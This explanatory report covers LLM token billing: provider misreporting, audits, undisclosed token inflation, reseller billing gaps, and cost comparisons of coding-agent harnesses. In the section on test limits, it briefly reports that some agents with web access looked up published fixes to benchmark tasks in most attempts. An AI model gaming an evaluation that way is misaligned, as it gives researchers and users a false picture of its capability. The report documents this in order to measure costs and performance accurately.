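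Velasco and colleagues ran all the models themselves, so their results don't measure how many providers misreport tokens. They expect some providers to be tempted to misreport despite contracts and reputations, citing carmakers that falsified emissions data. They also note that the market includes many small providers with less reputation to lose.

### Pricing by character

They propose charging by the character. If two ways of splitting the same text into tokens had different prices, a dishonest provider would report the more expensive one, so the incentive disappears only if every split costs the same. One possible split is into single characters, which are themselves tokens in the model's vocabulary. If the price of an answer is the sum of its token prices, it must therefore equal the sum of the prices of its characters. When every character has the same price, the bill is the number of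 characters times a fixed rate, and the customer can check it by counting.

To convert its prices to a per-character rate, a provider would multiply its price per token by the average number of tokens per character. If its answers average one token for every four characters, $40 per million tokens becomes $10 per million characters. The eight letters of "Damascus" would then cost the same as two tokens do now, however many tokens the provider reported.

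The provider's costs would still depend on tokens, so its margin would vary from one answer to the next. Velasco and colleagues estimated the effect for Llama-3.2-1B using 600 prompts in several languages. A provider with a 20% margin under token pricing would make a profit on 92.4% of answers after the change, and one with a 60% margin would on 94.1%. The losses came from answers with few characters per token, which were often in languages other than English. In their plain-language summary of *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, the researchers say the change would benefit speakers of those languages, who currently pay for more tokens because their text splits into smaller pieces.

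Velasco and colleagues acknowledge that a provider paid by the character can still gain by making its model wordier. Customers also can't count the characters in reasoning that the provider hides, so for an agent that reasons at length before each action, character pricing would protect them only on the visible output.

### A statistical test for misreported counts

Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2025), in *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models*, designed a test for an outside auditor who has access to the model's probabilities. The auditor sends the provider a prompt and receives a text with a token count. From the probabilities, the auditor estimates how many tokens the model uses on average to write exactly that text, and subtracts this from the reported count. The difference, E, updates a running score that starts at 1:

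new score = old score × (1 + λ × E),

where λ sets how much weight each answer gets. The auditor flags the provider if the score passes 20.

With an honest provider, E averages zero, so the score does not tend to rise. If λ is small enough to keep the score from going negative, the chance that an honest provider's score ever passes 20 is at most one in twenty. This limit holds however long the audit lasts, so the auditor can check the score after every answer and stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough.

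The test used a λ of 0.07 for Llama-3.2-1B. If a provider added exactly three tokens to every answer, the score would grow by 21% with each answer and pass 20 on the sixteenth. With one added token per answer, the score would take 45 answers to pass 20. Real answers vary, which slows the test down.

In simulations with three open-weight models, the test caught dishonest providers within about 70 answers. It raised no false alarms in 150 audits of an honest provider for each model.

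The test requires the model's probabilities, which limits who can use it. Anyone can obtain them for an open-weight model, but for Claude or GPT models the lab would have to grant access. Velasco and colleagues suggest that regulators could require this, and point to a provision of the EU AI Act that lets authorities see the source code of high-risk systems in some circumstances. The auditor also needs the text, so the test can't be used on reasoning that the provider withholds. *Token Inflation* (Hoque, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined this test and two schemes for auditing hidden reasoning, and found all three unreliable when they rely on evidence supplied by the provider.

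### Making the model write more

Even a perfect check of token counts would miss a provider that secretly makes its model write longer answers and then bills for them correctly. *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies this case. It defines token inflation as any undisclosed change by the provider that increases billable output, even if the provider says it made the change to improve the answers, so finding inflation doesn't reveal the provider's motive.

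The researchers tried five ways of lengthening answers on four open-weight models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, using 500 multiple-choice science questions. Every method made the average output of every model at least 10.2 times longer. Accuracy fell by 1.88 percentage points on average. The misreporting method from *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* raised the token count on the same questions by a factor of only 1.3 to 1.5.

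Another model, GPT-5.6, judged whether the answers looked natural. It accepted 98.5% of the normal answers and 97% of those lengthened by two of the methods, but only 25% of those from the method that added the most length. A provider that lengthened answers too much would therefore risk being noticed.

The tenfold increase starts from very short answers. Normal answers averaged 4 to 28 tokens, depending on the model, because a multiple-choice question needs little more than the chosen option. In the case with the smallest increase, the average rose from 28 tokens to 290, or roughly from a sentence to a few paragraphs. Some users would welcome the added explanation. A coding agent may already write hundreds of tokens per turn, and Chen and colleagues didn't test whether it could write ten times as much without slowing the work or attracting attention.

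### An audit that asks for more length

A customer rarely knows how long a model's normal answer would have been. Chen and colleagues avoid needing this information by asking the model for a longer answer and measuring how much the length increases. They found that once something has lengthened a model's answers, further attempts to lengthen them have much less effect.

A second push towards length makes the answer only a little longer because of how a model stops. After each token, the model either continues or produces a marker that ends the answer. The first push makes that marker much less likely, and the second can't lower its probability much further.

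In the audit, the customer sends each of 20 questions in two separate requests, once alone and once with an instruction to set out the reasoning step by step. The audit measures growth as the number of added tokens divided by the original token count plus one. An answer that doesn't get longer scores two points, growth of up to 60% scores one, and greater growth scores none.

| Tokens in the plain answer | Tokens when asked for reasoning | Growth | Points |
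|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 200 | 857% | 0 |
| 300 | 360 | 20% | 1 |
| 300 | 290 | None | 2 |

The customer then adds up the three highest scores. The maximum total is six, and the audit flags a service that reaches three. Because it uses only the highest scores, the audit can catch a provider that lengthens only some answers. It also means two or three unusual answers out of 20 are enough for a flag.

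Chen and colleagues tested the audit on the same four models with a different set of questions. They varied the share of requests that the provider inflated from none to all, and the audit raised an alarm 85.1% of the time on average across that range. When no requests were inflated, the false-alarm rate averaged less than 2%, but it varied with the model and its instructions. For Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, the rate was 0.09% with no instructions and 7.3% with the instruction "You are a helpful assistant."

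### The audit of 15 services

The researchers then audited 15 third-party commercial services that offered OpenAI's GPT models and flagged seven. The paper does not name the services.

| Advertised model | Services | Flagged | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini | 4 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| gpt-5.4-mini | 5 | 4 | 2, 3, 3, 3, 4 |
| gpt-5.4 | 3 | 2 | 1, 3, 3 |
| gpt-5.6-luna | 2 | 1 | 0, 3 |
| codex-auto-review | 1 | 0 | 1 |

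Seven flags among 15 services are far more than the laboratory false-alarm rates would produce if all the services were honest. A 2% rate would produce 0.3 false alarms on average, and even a 7.3% rate would produce only about one. But those rates were measured on four open-weight models, none of which the 15 services advertised.

The results also differ by model. The audit flagged none of the four services that advertised gpt-4o-mini, but seven of the other eleven. If the seven flags had been distributed at random, the chance of all four gpt-4o-mini services going unflagged would have been about one in twenty. This suggests that the newer models' own behavior may partly explain the flags.

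One such habit could be reasoning before the answer. OpenAI's newer models can do this, but gpt-4o-mini has no separate reasoning stage. The audit assumes that customers can see all the output they pay for, but they can't see hidden reasoning. Suppose an honest service reports 405 tokens for a plain question, 400 for hidden reasoning and 5 for the answer. When the auditor asks for visible steps, the answer grows to 150 tokens and the total rises only 36%, to 550, which scores one point. If the model happens to use 150 fewer reasoning tokens on the second attempt, the total falls to 400, which scores two. A few results like these among 20 questions would get an honest service flagged.

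Model habits may not fully explain the scores. The two services advertising gpt-5.6-luna scored 0 and 3, so at least one of them may have changed something, although different reasoning settings or chance could also produce that gap. Six of the seven flagged services scored exactly 3 and would not have been flagged with one point less.

Chen and colleagues don't report sending the same questions to OpenAI directly, which would be the obvious control. If OpenAI's own service scored 3 on gpt-5.4-mini, the flags on resellers of that model would mean little, but a score of 0 would make those resellers look much more suspicious. They say the flags aren't conclusive evidence of deliberate inflation, and that the results should be investigated further before anyone accuses a provider.

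The audit is even less informative about the labs. If a reseller adds hidden instructions to a lab's model, auditors can compare its answers with those from the lab's own service. If a lab trained its model to write more than necessary, every reseller and independent harness would receive the longer answers, and there might be no shorter version of the model to compare them with.

### The 62.8% billing gap

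Chen and colleagues cite an earlier audit by Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, which found billing deviations of up to 62.8%. A gateway is a reseller that gives customers access to several companies' models through one account. The researchers tested ten of them, also without naming them.

For the billing test, they held the same 25-turn conversation five times with each model on each gateway. They multiplied the gateway's reported token counts by its published prices and compared the result with the actual charge. On gpt-4o, eight of the ten gateways charged exactly the expected amount. One charged 7.6% too much, and the last charged 11.09 instead of 6.81, which is the 62.8% gap.

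This gap therefore comes from one gateway and one model, and it isn't evidence of inflated token counts. The gateway reported about 213,000 output tokens, only 6% more than OpenAI's own service used for the same conversations. Its customers paid too much because the charge didn't match the published prices, an error they could find by multiplying the reported token counts by those prices.

A gateway can pass the same test while reporting far more tokens than OpenAI's service. One of the eight gateways with no gap reported about 365,000 output tokens, 82% more than OpenAI's service. Its bill matched because the researchers calculated the expected cost from the gateway's own count. The difference could come from longer answers, a different model or a false count, and the billing comparison can't distinguish between these.

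Missing cache discounts are also hard to see in this test. OpenAI's service applied its cache discount to nearly half the input tokens in these conversations, while Lin and colleagues counted no discounted input for seven of the ten gateways. If a gateway didn't offer the discount or failed to apply it, they calculated the expected cost without it, so its absence didn't show up as a gap. For coding agents, a missing discount could matter more than any error the test found, since the input in the thirty-turn example costs about six times as much without caching.

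Lin and colleagues also found signs that some gateways had substituted other models. They trained software to recognise models by their answers. It identified 97% of the answers from OpenAI's own service as gpt-5, but only 13% of those from one gateway that advertised gpt-5. If some of the 15 services in Chen and colleagues' audit also substituted models, that could have produced or hidden flags without any attempt to lengthen answers.

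### Signed receipts for each call

Audits like these look for signs of a problem from outside. Du, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Where Did My Tokens Go?*, propose TokenProv, a system that would record evidence as the work happens, across the harness, the provider that runs the model and any broker that passes requests between them.

The user signs limits, such as which models the agent may use, how many calls it may make and how much it may spend. Each call to a model gets its own identifier. The harness and the broker both sign when the request passes between them, and so do the broker and the provider. The provider issues a receipt with the token count and the charge. An auditor can later check that every accepted call has exactly one receipt, that the calls stayed within the user's limits and that the charges add up to the bill.

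The provider would show that a token count is genuine by running the model inside protected hardware that certifies what it computed, or by producing a cryptographic proof. This answers the main objection of Hoque and colleagues, who also call for evidence that the provider doesn't control. Such evidence matters particularly for a vendor-built harness, because one company may write the harness, sell the access and run the model, and would then provide all the signatures between those stages.

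In tests with five models, the signed-receipt prototype added 54 to 66 milliseconds of processing per request, and throughput stayed between 94% and 107% of normal. The auditor rejected all 1,600 attempted frauds. The system has been tested only as a prototype, and it would need the cooperation of every company involved.

TokenProv deals more directly with the harness than the other proposals discussed here. In Du and colleagues' opening example, a user authorises two calls to draft and check a summary, and the harness adds a third. The receipts would expose the extra call because it exceeds the limit. But nobody knows in advance how many calls a coding task will take, so a user would have to set a generous limit. The receipts would not reveal an unnecessary call within that limit, because it would have a valid signature, an accurate token count and a correct price.

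## Experiments that run the same model in different harnesses

To find out whether an agent needed the calls it made, researchers run the same model on the same tasks in several harnesses and compare how many tasks it solves and how many tokens it uses in each. If the model uses far more tokens in a vendor-built harness than in an independent one but solves no more tasks, the extra tokens probably did little for the user.

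This design can detect waste caused by the harness but not waste caused by the model's training. A difference between harnesses also has several possible causes. The makers of the harness that uses more tokens may have added features or safety rules, or tuned it for a different model from the one tested.

### imec's test of three harnesses

In September 2026, imec ran Claude Code, Codex and Pi with their default settings on 64 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming problems from real projects. It used two open-weight models, Qwen3.8-27B from Alibaba and GLM-5.3-Flash from Zhipu, on rented GPUs, so neither Anthropic nor OpenAI earned anything from the tokens.

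| Model | Harness | Solved | Input tokens | Output tokens | Hours | Rental cost | Cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Claude Code | 33 of 64 | 446 million | 3.7 million | 2.26 | $10.26 | $0.31 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Codex | 31 of 64 | 331 million | 3.3 million | 2.07 | $9.40 | $0.30 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Pi | 28 of 64 | 349 million | 3.7 million | 2.24 | $10.17 | $0.36 |
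| GLM-5.3-Flash | Claude Code | 32 of 64 | 480 million | 4.0 million | 2.48 | $45.04 | $1.41 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Codex | 33 of 64 | 192 million | 2.1 million | 1.26 | $22.88 | $0.69 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Pi | 32 of 64 | 366 million | 3.8 million | 2.48 | $45.04 | $1.41 |

The rental cost is the running time multiplied by the hourly rate, which was $4.54 for the one processor Qwen needed and $18.16 for the four GLM needed. imec's summary lists the cost of a solved task as $0.35 or $0.70, depending on the harness and model. Those figures appear to be the cost per task attempted, since rental costs of $22.88 and $45.04 divided by 64 tasks come to $0.36 and $0.70. About half the attempts failed, so a solved task cost roughly twice as much.

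The models solved between 44% and 52% of the tasks, whichever harness they ran in, but token use varied far more. With GLM, Claude Code used 2.5 times as many input tokens as Codex and solved one task fewer.

These results don't fit the prediction that vendor-built harnesses waste tokens and independent ones save them. Codex, which OpenAI makes, was the leanest harness with both models. Pi, whose makers sell no tokens, cost as much as Claude Code with GLM and slightly more per solved task with Qwen. Anthropic's harness in particular could still be wasteful, because Claude Code used the most input with both models.

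Claude Code and Pi took equally long with GLM, so renting by the hour hides part of the difference between them. For a customer who pays by the token, the GLM tasks would cost about twice as much in Claude Code as in Codex, and 9% more in Claude Code than in Pi, assuming the price ratios of most Claude models and the cache hit rates imec measured.

During the test, one or two agents in Pi kept getting stuck, repeating the same text until imec's software stopped them after four hours. imec left those runs out of Pi's figures, so the figures understate what a Pi user would have paid at the time. In version 2.1.233 of Claude Code, a fault cut the share of input read from the cache from about 97% to 30%. At the price ratios above, the same input would cost seven times as much. A later version fixed the problem, and imec used that version for its results.

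### What a harness sends before any work starts

Much of the public argument about Claude Code concerns the size of its first request. *Claude Code, OpenCode, and π (pi)*, an experiment from May 2026, measured this by giving each harness nearly the smallest possible task, getting the word "hello" from Claude Haiku 4.5 on Amazon's cloud, and recording everything the harness sent.

| Harness | Tools | Input tokens | Cost of the first request | Cost of a repeat request |
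|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27 | 28,407 | $0.0391 | $0.0031 |
| OpenCode | 12 | 12,374 | $0.0170 | $0.0014 |
| Pi | 5 | 2,768 | $0.0031 | $0.0031 |

Claude Code sent ten times as many tokens as Pi, and its first request cost more than twelve times as much. The author calculates that a repeat request would cost the same in both, because Claude Code's opening text would come from the cache at a discount. Pi got no discount because its prompt was below Haiku 4.5's 4,096-token minimum for caching.

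That equality wouldn't last in a real session, because Pi's conversation would pass 4,096 tokens after a few files and also qualify for the discount. In the earlier thirty-turn example, Claude Code's extra 25,600 tokens would add $3.85 without caching and $0.53 with it. The whole cached input in that example cost $1.18, so $0.53 is still a large addition.

Whether the opening text is waste depends on whether the user needs the features it supports. About two thirds of Claude Code's opening text is tool descriptions, including those for starting subagents, scheduling work and sending notifications. Its instructions also contain about 5,000 characters on a memory that carries over between sessions. Someone who only wants a bug fixed pays for this text without using those features.

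Safety rules also make prompts longer. Claude Code's description of its command-line tool has 10,637 characters and includes rules against accidentally overwriting shared work or saving passwords into a project. OpenCode's description of the same tool has 9,936 characters and similar rules, though its makers don't profit from longer prompts. Pi's has 248 characters and no such rules. The author, who prefers OpenCode, argues that teams using Pi would end up writing many of these rules themselves. The experiment didn't test whether the rules prevent accidents or how the harnesses perform on real work.

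Systima found a larger gap in July 2026, when it compared two harnesses on a Claude model in *Claude Code sends 33k tokens before reading the prompt; OpenCode sends 7k*. The company normally used OpenCode and had noticed that its usage meter rose much faster in Claude Code. It recorded the traffic between each harness and Anthropic's servers and concluded that Claude Code was far less efficient in both its opening text and its use of the cache.

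On a task with several steps, however, Claude Code used about 121,000 tokens and OpenCode about 132,000. If those totals include text that the harness sent repeatedly, Claude Code could have made at most three full requests with its 33,000-token opening, while OpenCode could have made up to eighteen. Claude Code apparently made up for its long opening by doing more in each request.

Harnesses that use similar total numbers of tokens can still produce different bills. Eden AI, which sells access to many companies' models, reports Systima's finding that Claude Code stored up to 54 times as many tokens in the cache as OpenCode did on the same task. Reading a 33,000-token opening from the cache costs the same as 3,300 ordinary input tokens, but storing it again costs the same as 41,250. A harness that keeps changing its opening text has to keep storing it again, so it can cost more even if it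 sends fewer tokens.

Systima (2026) told critics that it had used an older model for these measurements to save money, and had run the tests on a subscription through a separate program called Meridian. It expected a newer model to change the agent's behavior more than it would change the size of the opening.

Subagents might multiply the overhead. In the online discussion of Systima's post, one user said Claude Code started seven subagents on a large task and used up the allowance before any had finished. The user wondered whether Anthropic saw this as an easy way to earn more from corporate accounts. Another commenter suggested that the cause was technical, because subagents that start at the same moment can't read a cache that none of them has finished writing. If all seven began with the same 30,000 tokens, writing that text to the cache seven times would cost nearly five times as much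 as writing it once and reading it six times. The commenters were guessing about how Claude Code works, and some reported that caching worked properly for them.

### Complete tasks on other companies' models

A harness adds more than the opening text. *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (Weinberger and Hozez, 2026) compared Claude Code with Pi on 24 small programming tasks, using six large open-weight models and also Claude Sonnet 5. In matched runs, a successful solution cost 5 to 30 times as much in Claude Code as in Pi, although success rates were similar.

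Claude Code's opening text was 12 to 15 times as long as Pi's, and its agents took 2 to 7 times as many turns. About half of Claude Code's tool calls ran tests, compared with 22% of Pi's. The extra testing couldn't improve results much because nearly every attempt already succeeded, but it might be worth its cost on harder tasks. Each task involved fewer than four files, so the opening text made up an unusually large share of the cost.

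The number of extra turns depended on the model. In Claude Code, Kimi-K2.7-Code finished in about ten turns, while GLM-5.2 and two other models came close to the turn limit on tasks they solved in Pi within seven turns. Some of the extra turns probably came from a poor match between the harness and models it wasn't designed for, since Claude Code's instructions alone should have affected all the models in much the same way.

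Harder tasks narrow the gap. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in Claude Code and in two independent harnesses, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, the latter of which gives the model only a command line. The table shows the average cost per attempt for the five models with list prices on the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, an older set of real programming problems.

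| Model | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode | Highest cost ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 1.95 yuan | 1.02 yuan | 0.54 yuan | 3.6 |
| HY4-Preview | 2.64 yuan | 3.67 yuan | 2.02 yuan | 1.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.98 yuan | 1.02 yuan | 0.66 yuan | 1.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.31 yuan | 0.35 yuan | 0.41 yuan | 1.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $0.42 | $0.39 | $0.39 | 1.08 |

Claude Code was the most expensive with two of the five models, mini-SWE-agent with two and OpenCode with one. Claude Code was the cheapest with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

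The size of a harness's opening text was a poor predictor of total token use. Claude Code's was 16,600 tokens, OpenCode's 7,000 and mini-SWE-agent's 800. Yet DeepSeek-V4-Flash used the most tokens in mini-SWE-agent, because it needed 141 steps there and only 104 in Claude Code. Unlike Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent never summarises a long conversation, so each extra step also increased the number of tokens used in later steps.

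Over two runs, GLM-5.3-Flash succeeded in 41 of 90 attempts in Claude Code and 36 of 90 in OpenCode, a difference that could easily be chance. Each solved task cost 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 yuan in OpenCode. Someone running GLM in Claude Code would pay about three times as much for little or no benefit, but the money would go to Zhipu or another host, not to Anthropic.

Independent harnesses also differ widely in token use. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran two models in OpenCode, OpenHands and Goose, none of which comes from a company that sells those models. They reported that OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose, while the share of tasks solved differed by at most 8 percentage points.

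The fortyfold figure is probably too high. It implies that Goose used only about 750 tokens per turn with the model Qwen 3.6 Plus, which is very few for an agent that resends its whole conversation every turn. Vats and Golev took Goose's totals from a different kind of record, which may leave out repeated text. They counted tokens the same way for OpenCode and OpenHands, whose totals differed by a factor of 1.4 with one model and 1.8 with the other. Differences of that size can arise even when the harness developers don't sell tokens.

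*Pairing Matters* (2026), a comparison of lightweight coding agents on 100 tasks, also reports that changing the harness while keeping the same model changed the number of tokens used per solved task by a factor of 9 to 18. That figure counts tokens without adjusting for cache discounts, so the difference in cost could be much smaller.

### Vendor harnesses with their own models

Most Claude Code customers run Claude models, and the incentive argument is about these customers. For them, the evidence points to much smaller differences between harnesses. In Liu and Han's test with Claude Opus 5.5, an attempt cost 8% more in Claude Code than in either independent harness. Claude Code solved 36 or 37 of the 45 hard tasks in each of three runs, while mini-SWE-agent solved 37 and OpenCode solved 38. The cost per solved task was 14% higher in Claude Code than in the cheapest harness.

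The low price of cached tokens helps explain why Claude Code's long opening made so little difference. At Opus 5.5's cache price, 15,800 extra opening tokens cost about as much per step as 800 new ones.

Liu and Han also tested the three harnesses with Opus 5.5 on several hundred easier tasks. Claude Code solved 95.1% of the 391 tasks that all three completed, compared with 93.1% for mini-SWE-agent and 93.4% for OpenCode. That lead could be due to chance, but if it is real, some users would pay 8% more for it.

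Other tests with a lab's own model had similar results. *kw-bench* (Salapa, 2026) gave agents a fictional tax investigation covering five years of accounts in three generations of business software. With Opus 5.5, Claude Code scored 1.000 out of 1 and cost $5.89, while the independent harness micro-cc scored 0.9986 and cost $5.80. Liu and Han also ran DeepSeek's own harness with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The harness solved 21 of the 45 hard tasks, within the range of the other harnesses. It cost 1.04 yuan per attempt, 2% more than the most expensive of the others and 58% more than OpenCode.

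In all three comparisons, the vendor's harness cost the most to run on the vendor's own model, but only 2% to 8% more than the next most expensive harness. A company that deliberately padded its harness might settle for a gap that small because customers would hardly notice it. Slightly longer instructions would explain the gap equally well, and with so few runs, it may be partly due to chance.

*CyberGym-E2E* (2026), a benchmark for computer-security work, reports that agents in OpenHands, an independent harness, cost substantially more and succeeded less often than agents in the other harnesses, which included the vendor-built Claude Code and Codex. OpenHands filled the model's context much faster, while the others searched for the relevant lines and read only those. Claude Code also kept a list of tasks, which helped it avoid reading the same file twice.

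A vendor's harness can perform badly with another company's model. Salapa's tax investigation gave four harnesses two hours each with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. OpenCode scored 0.542 and micro-cc 0.528, but Claude Code and Codex both scored zero. Salapa says one reason is that the labs designed their harnesses' tools and defaults for their own models. Experiments that run Claude Code or Codex on open-weight models, including imec's, may therefore overstate the waste that ordinary customers of Anthropic and OpenAI pay for.

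A harness that suits a model poorly can waste tokens that the harness's maker doesn't sell. Weinberger and Hozez ran Claude Sonnet 5 in a harness made by DeepSeek, which by default used heavy reasoning for every ordinary request. When they let a separate program adjust the reasoning effort, the average cost fell by 75%, from 27.5 to 7 cents per run, and the agent still solved the task in all 15 runs. The revenue from the unnecessary reasoning would have gone to Anthropic, a competitor of DeepSeek. The same adjustment in Claude Code saved about 19%, so its default left less to cut on these five small tasks.

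That result also points to a gap in the closest comparison for Claude Code. Liu and Han set reasoning effort to high in all three harnesses for Opus 5.5, so their 8% figure doesn't include any difference in default effort. Ordinary users mostly keep the defaults, and a vendor that wanted to sell more tokens could do so more easily by setting a high default effort than by including a long list of tools.

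### Whether vendor harnesses solve more

A vendor could defend a costly harness by showing that its model solves more tasks with it. The company Endor Labs has tested this on 200 tasks in which an agent must write missing code for a real project. The agent isn't told that the original code fixed a security hole. Endor Labs checks whether the new code works, and then whether it is secure.

Its main comparison is with Cursor, a coding tool whose maker resells other companies' models. *GPT-5.5 Sets a New Code Security Record with Cursor, not Codex* (Plate, 2026) reported that GPT-5.5 wrote working code for 87.2% of the tasks in Cursor but 61.5% in Codex. The adjusted scores in the table come from Endor Labs' *Agent Security League* for GPT-5.5 and from *Claude Sonnet 5 with Cursor* (Compagna, 2026) for the Claude models.

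| Model | Vendor's harness | Working code in Cursor | Working code in vendor's harness | Secure code in Cursor | Secure code in vendor's harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 84.9% | 62.6% | 24.0% | 22.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Claude Code | 72.6% | 59.8% | 29.0% | 19.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Code | 75.4% | 73.7% | 20.7% | 14.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Code | 79.9% | 76.5% | 18.4% | 16.8% |
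| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Code | 84.9% | 78.2% | 11.2% | 10.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Code | 63.1% | 83.2% | 15.6% | 19.6% |

Cursor did better with five of the six models. If each attempt cost the same, each working solution from GPT-5.5 would cost 36% more in Codex than in Cursor. Endor Labs didn't publish token costs with these scores, so the actual difference could be larger or smaller.

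Codex's low score seems to come partly from the harness. Plate examined 30 tasks that GPT-5.5 failed in Codex but that at least one other combination of harness and model solved. The older GPT-5.4 also failed 16 of them in Codex. Plate suggests that Codex handles some kinds of project differently, but doesn't identify the cause.

One case with Fable 5 shows how a small rule in the harness can change the result. *Claude Fable 5, take two* (Compagna, 2026) reports that the model first wrote a secure version of some file-handling code. Claude Code rejected the edit because the model hadn't yet read the file it was changing, a rule presumably meant to prevent careless edits. When the model wrote the code again, it left out one of the security checks.

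Sonnet 5 produced more working code in Claude Code, a vendor-built harness, than in Cursor, mainly because it ran out of time less often. Compagna found that it ran out of time on 20 of the 200 tasks in Claude Code and 65 in Cursor. On tasks that it completed in both, it typically took 32 turns in Claude Code and 46 in Cursor. Compagna reported in *Best in Class, Novel in Method* that Claude Code later achieved the best adjusted result on the benchmark with Claude Opus 5, when 73.7% of the solutions worked and 32.4% were also secure.

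METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, compared the labs' harnesses with simple ones of its own. It measured each model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes about half the time. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in ReAct, a simple loop in which the model acts and then reads the result. It also tested GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe, which generates several possible actions at each step and carries out the one it rates highest.

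Neither vendor's harness was clearly better than the one it was compared with. METR resampled its results many times to see how much they depended on the particular tasks. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, about what chance would produce, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. METR also raised Claude Code's token budget from 8 million to 32 million, and the time horizon barely changed.

These results make it harder to argue that a lab's own harness needs extra tokens for its model to perform well. But METR's agents worked alone, while people usually use Claude Code and Codex interactively and correct them as they work. Features that help a person follow or redirect the work could justify the tokens they use even if they don't improve scores on such tests.

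### How much the tests can show

Small differences in the number of solved tasks mean little. When Liu and Han ran the same model in the same harness twice, typically 13% of the outcomes on the 45 hard tasks changed. Switching harnesses also changed 13%. With 45 tasks, a test would detect a true difference of 13 percentage points only about half the time, and detecting a 5-point difference reliably takes about 445 tasks. The largest gap between harnesses in imec's test was 5 tasks out of 64, or 8 points.

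Even a larger test can mislead if researchers run it only once. In Liu and Han's first run of 445 tasks with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of one another. In the second, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, a difference that would have been statistically significant on its own. Over both runs, the gap was 1.8 points and not significant. Large cost differences were more stable. With GLM-5.3-Flash and HY4-Preview, the harnesses ranked in the same order by cost in both runs.

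Flawed tasks can hide differences in quality. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro tasks are broken, often because the tests reject correct solutions or the instructions leave out something the tests require. If the same share of imec's 64 tasks were broken, that would be about 19 tasks.

Agents can also find the answers online. Liu and Han found that in early runs with web access, the DeepSeek and Qwen models had looked up the published fix in 312 of 439 attempts. They discarded those results and cut off the agents' web access. imec's agents did have web access, and imec reran its whole experiment more than once after noticing unwanted behavior that its article doesn't describe. If a model copies a solution, the test measures how many tokens it takes to find the answer, which may be far fewer than it takes to work it out.

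Results also go out of date quickly. Liu and Han note that popular harnesses release more than two new versions a day, and they used several versions of Claude Code in their study. The caching fault that imec found could have made Claude Code look several times more expensive to someone who tested it while the fault was present.

Many of the testers have commercial interests. Endor Labs sells software that finds security problems in code, and its benchmark found that the best agents leave most vulnerabilities open, which gives customers a reason to buy that software. Weinberger and Hozez work for PointFive, which sells tools for reducing cloud costs. The data and test code from Weinberger and Hozez's tests and from Liu and Han's first round of runs are public, so others can check them.

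## What extra tokens buy: measured agent runs and company records

An agent that uses more tokens on a task may be doing extra useful work, or it may be stuck. It's hard to tell which by comparing harnesses, because they differ in their instructions and tools as well as their token use. A more direct test is to run one agent on the same task several times and check whether the runs that used more tokens succeeded more often.

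*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) did this with eight models in OpenHands, an independent harness. Each model attempted all 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified four times, for 16,000 runs. The models were Claude Sonnet 3.7, 4 and 4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, and the open-weight Kimi-K2 and Qwen3-Coder. The labs have since released stronger models.

### Where the tokens went

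The average coding task used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a chat about code and 3,500 times as many as a single reasoning question. Input tokens made up most of the difference and, even with cache discounts, most of the cost.

Bai and colleagues found that reading text from the cache was the largest cost in every phase of Claude Sonnet 4.5's work. The earlier thirty-turn session costs $1.56 with output included. Rereading cached text is again the largest part at 70 cents, followed by storing new text at 49 cents and writing output at 38 cents.

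Sonnet 4.5 used about a third of its turns to make and debug the fix, and slightly fewer to search the code for the cause. In one run traced turn by turn, the cost of rereading rose slowly and steadily. The sudden jumps in cost came when the agent opened files, ran tests or wrote scripts.

### Costlier runs of the same task

When a model attempted the same problem four times, the most expensive run cost on average about twice as much as the cheapest. In the most extreme case, one run used 30 times as many tokens as another. So a customer bill that doubles from one job to a similar one is not unusual.

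A twofold cost gap between the highest and lowest of four runs suggests that costs typically vary by about a third around their average. A customer would then need to run the same task roughly 200 times in each of two products to have a good chance of noticing that one used 10% more tokens.

Bai and colleagues ranked the four runs of each problem by cost to see whether the more expensive runs succeeded more often. Success rose slightly from the cheapest run to the second cheapest, then levelled off. The more expensive runs were also much more likely to open or edit the same file repeatedly.

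Comparing runs of the same problem removes the effect of difficulty, but it doesn't show what would happen if the agent had fewer tokens. An agent that finds the right fix early stops early, while one that starts badly needs more tokens to recover. If every run had to stop at the token count of the shortest, some agents that recovered would have failed. The finding shows that a high token count is a poor sign of good work on any one run. Measuring the value of extra tokens requires an experiment that changes the budget. METR quadrupled Claude Code's budget and saw almost no change in the results.

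### Differences between models

All eight models ran in the same harness, so differences in token use came mostly from the models. On average, Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi-K2 used over 1.5 million more tokens per task than GPT-5. The models ranked in much the same order by token use on the 230 problems that all of them solved, so harder problems alone don't explain the heavier use. The models that used more tokens opened and edited more files, and in some models about half of those actions repeated an earlier one on the same file.

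Models that used more tokens generally solved more problems, but there were large exceptions. GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 did well at low cost, while Kimi-K2 cost the most and solved the fewest.

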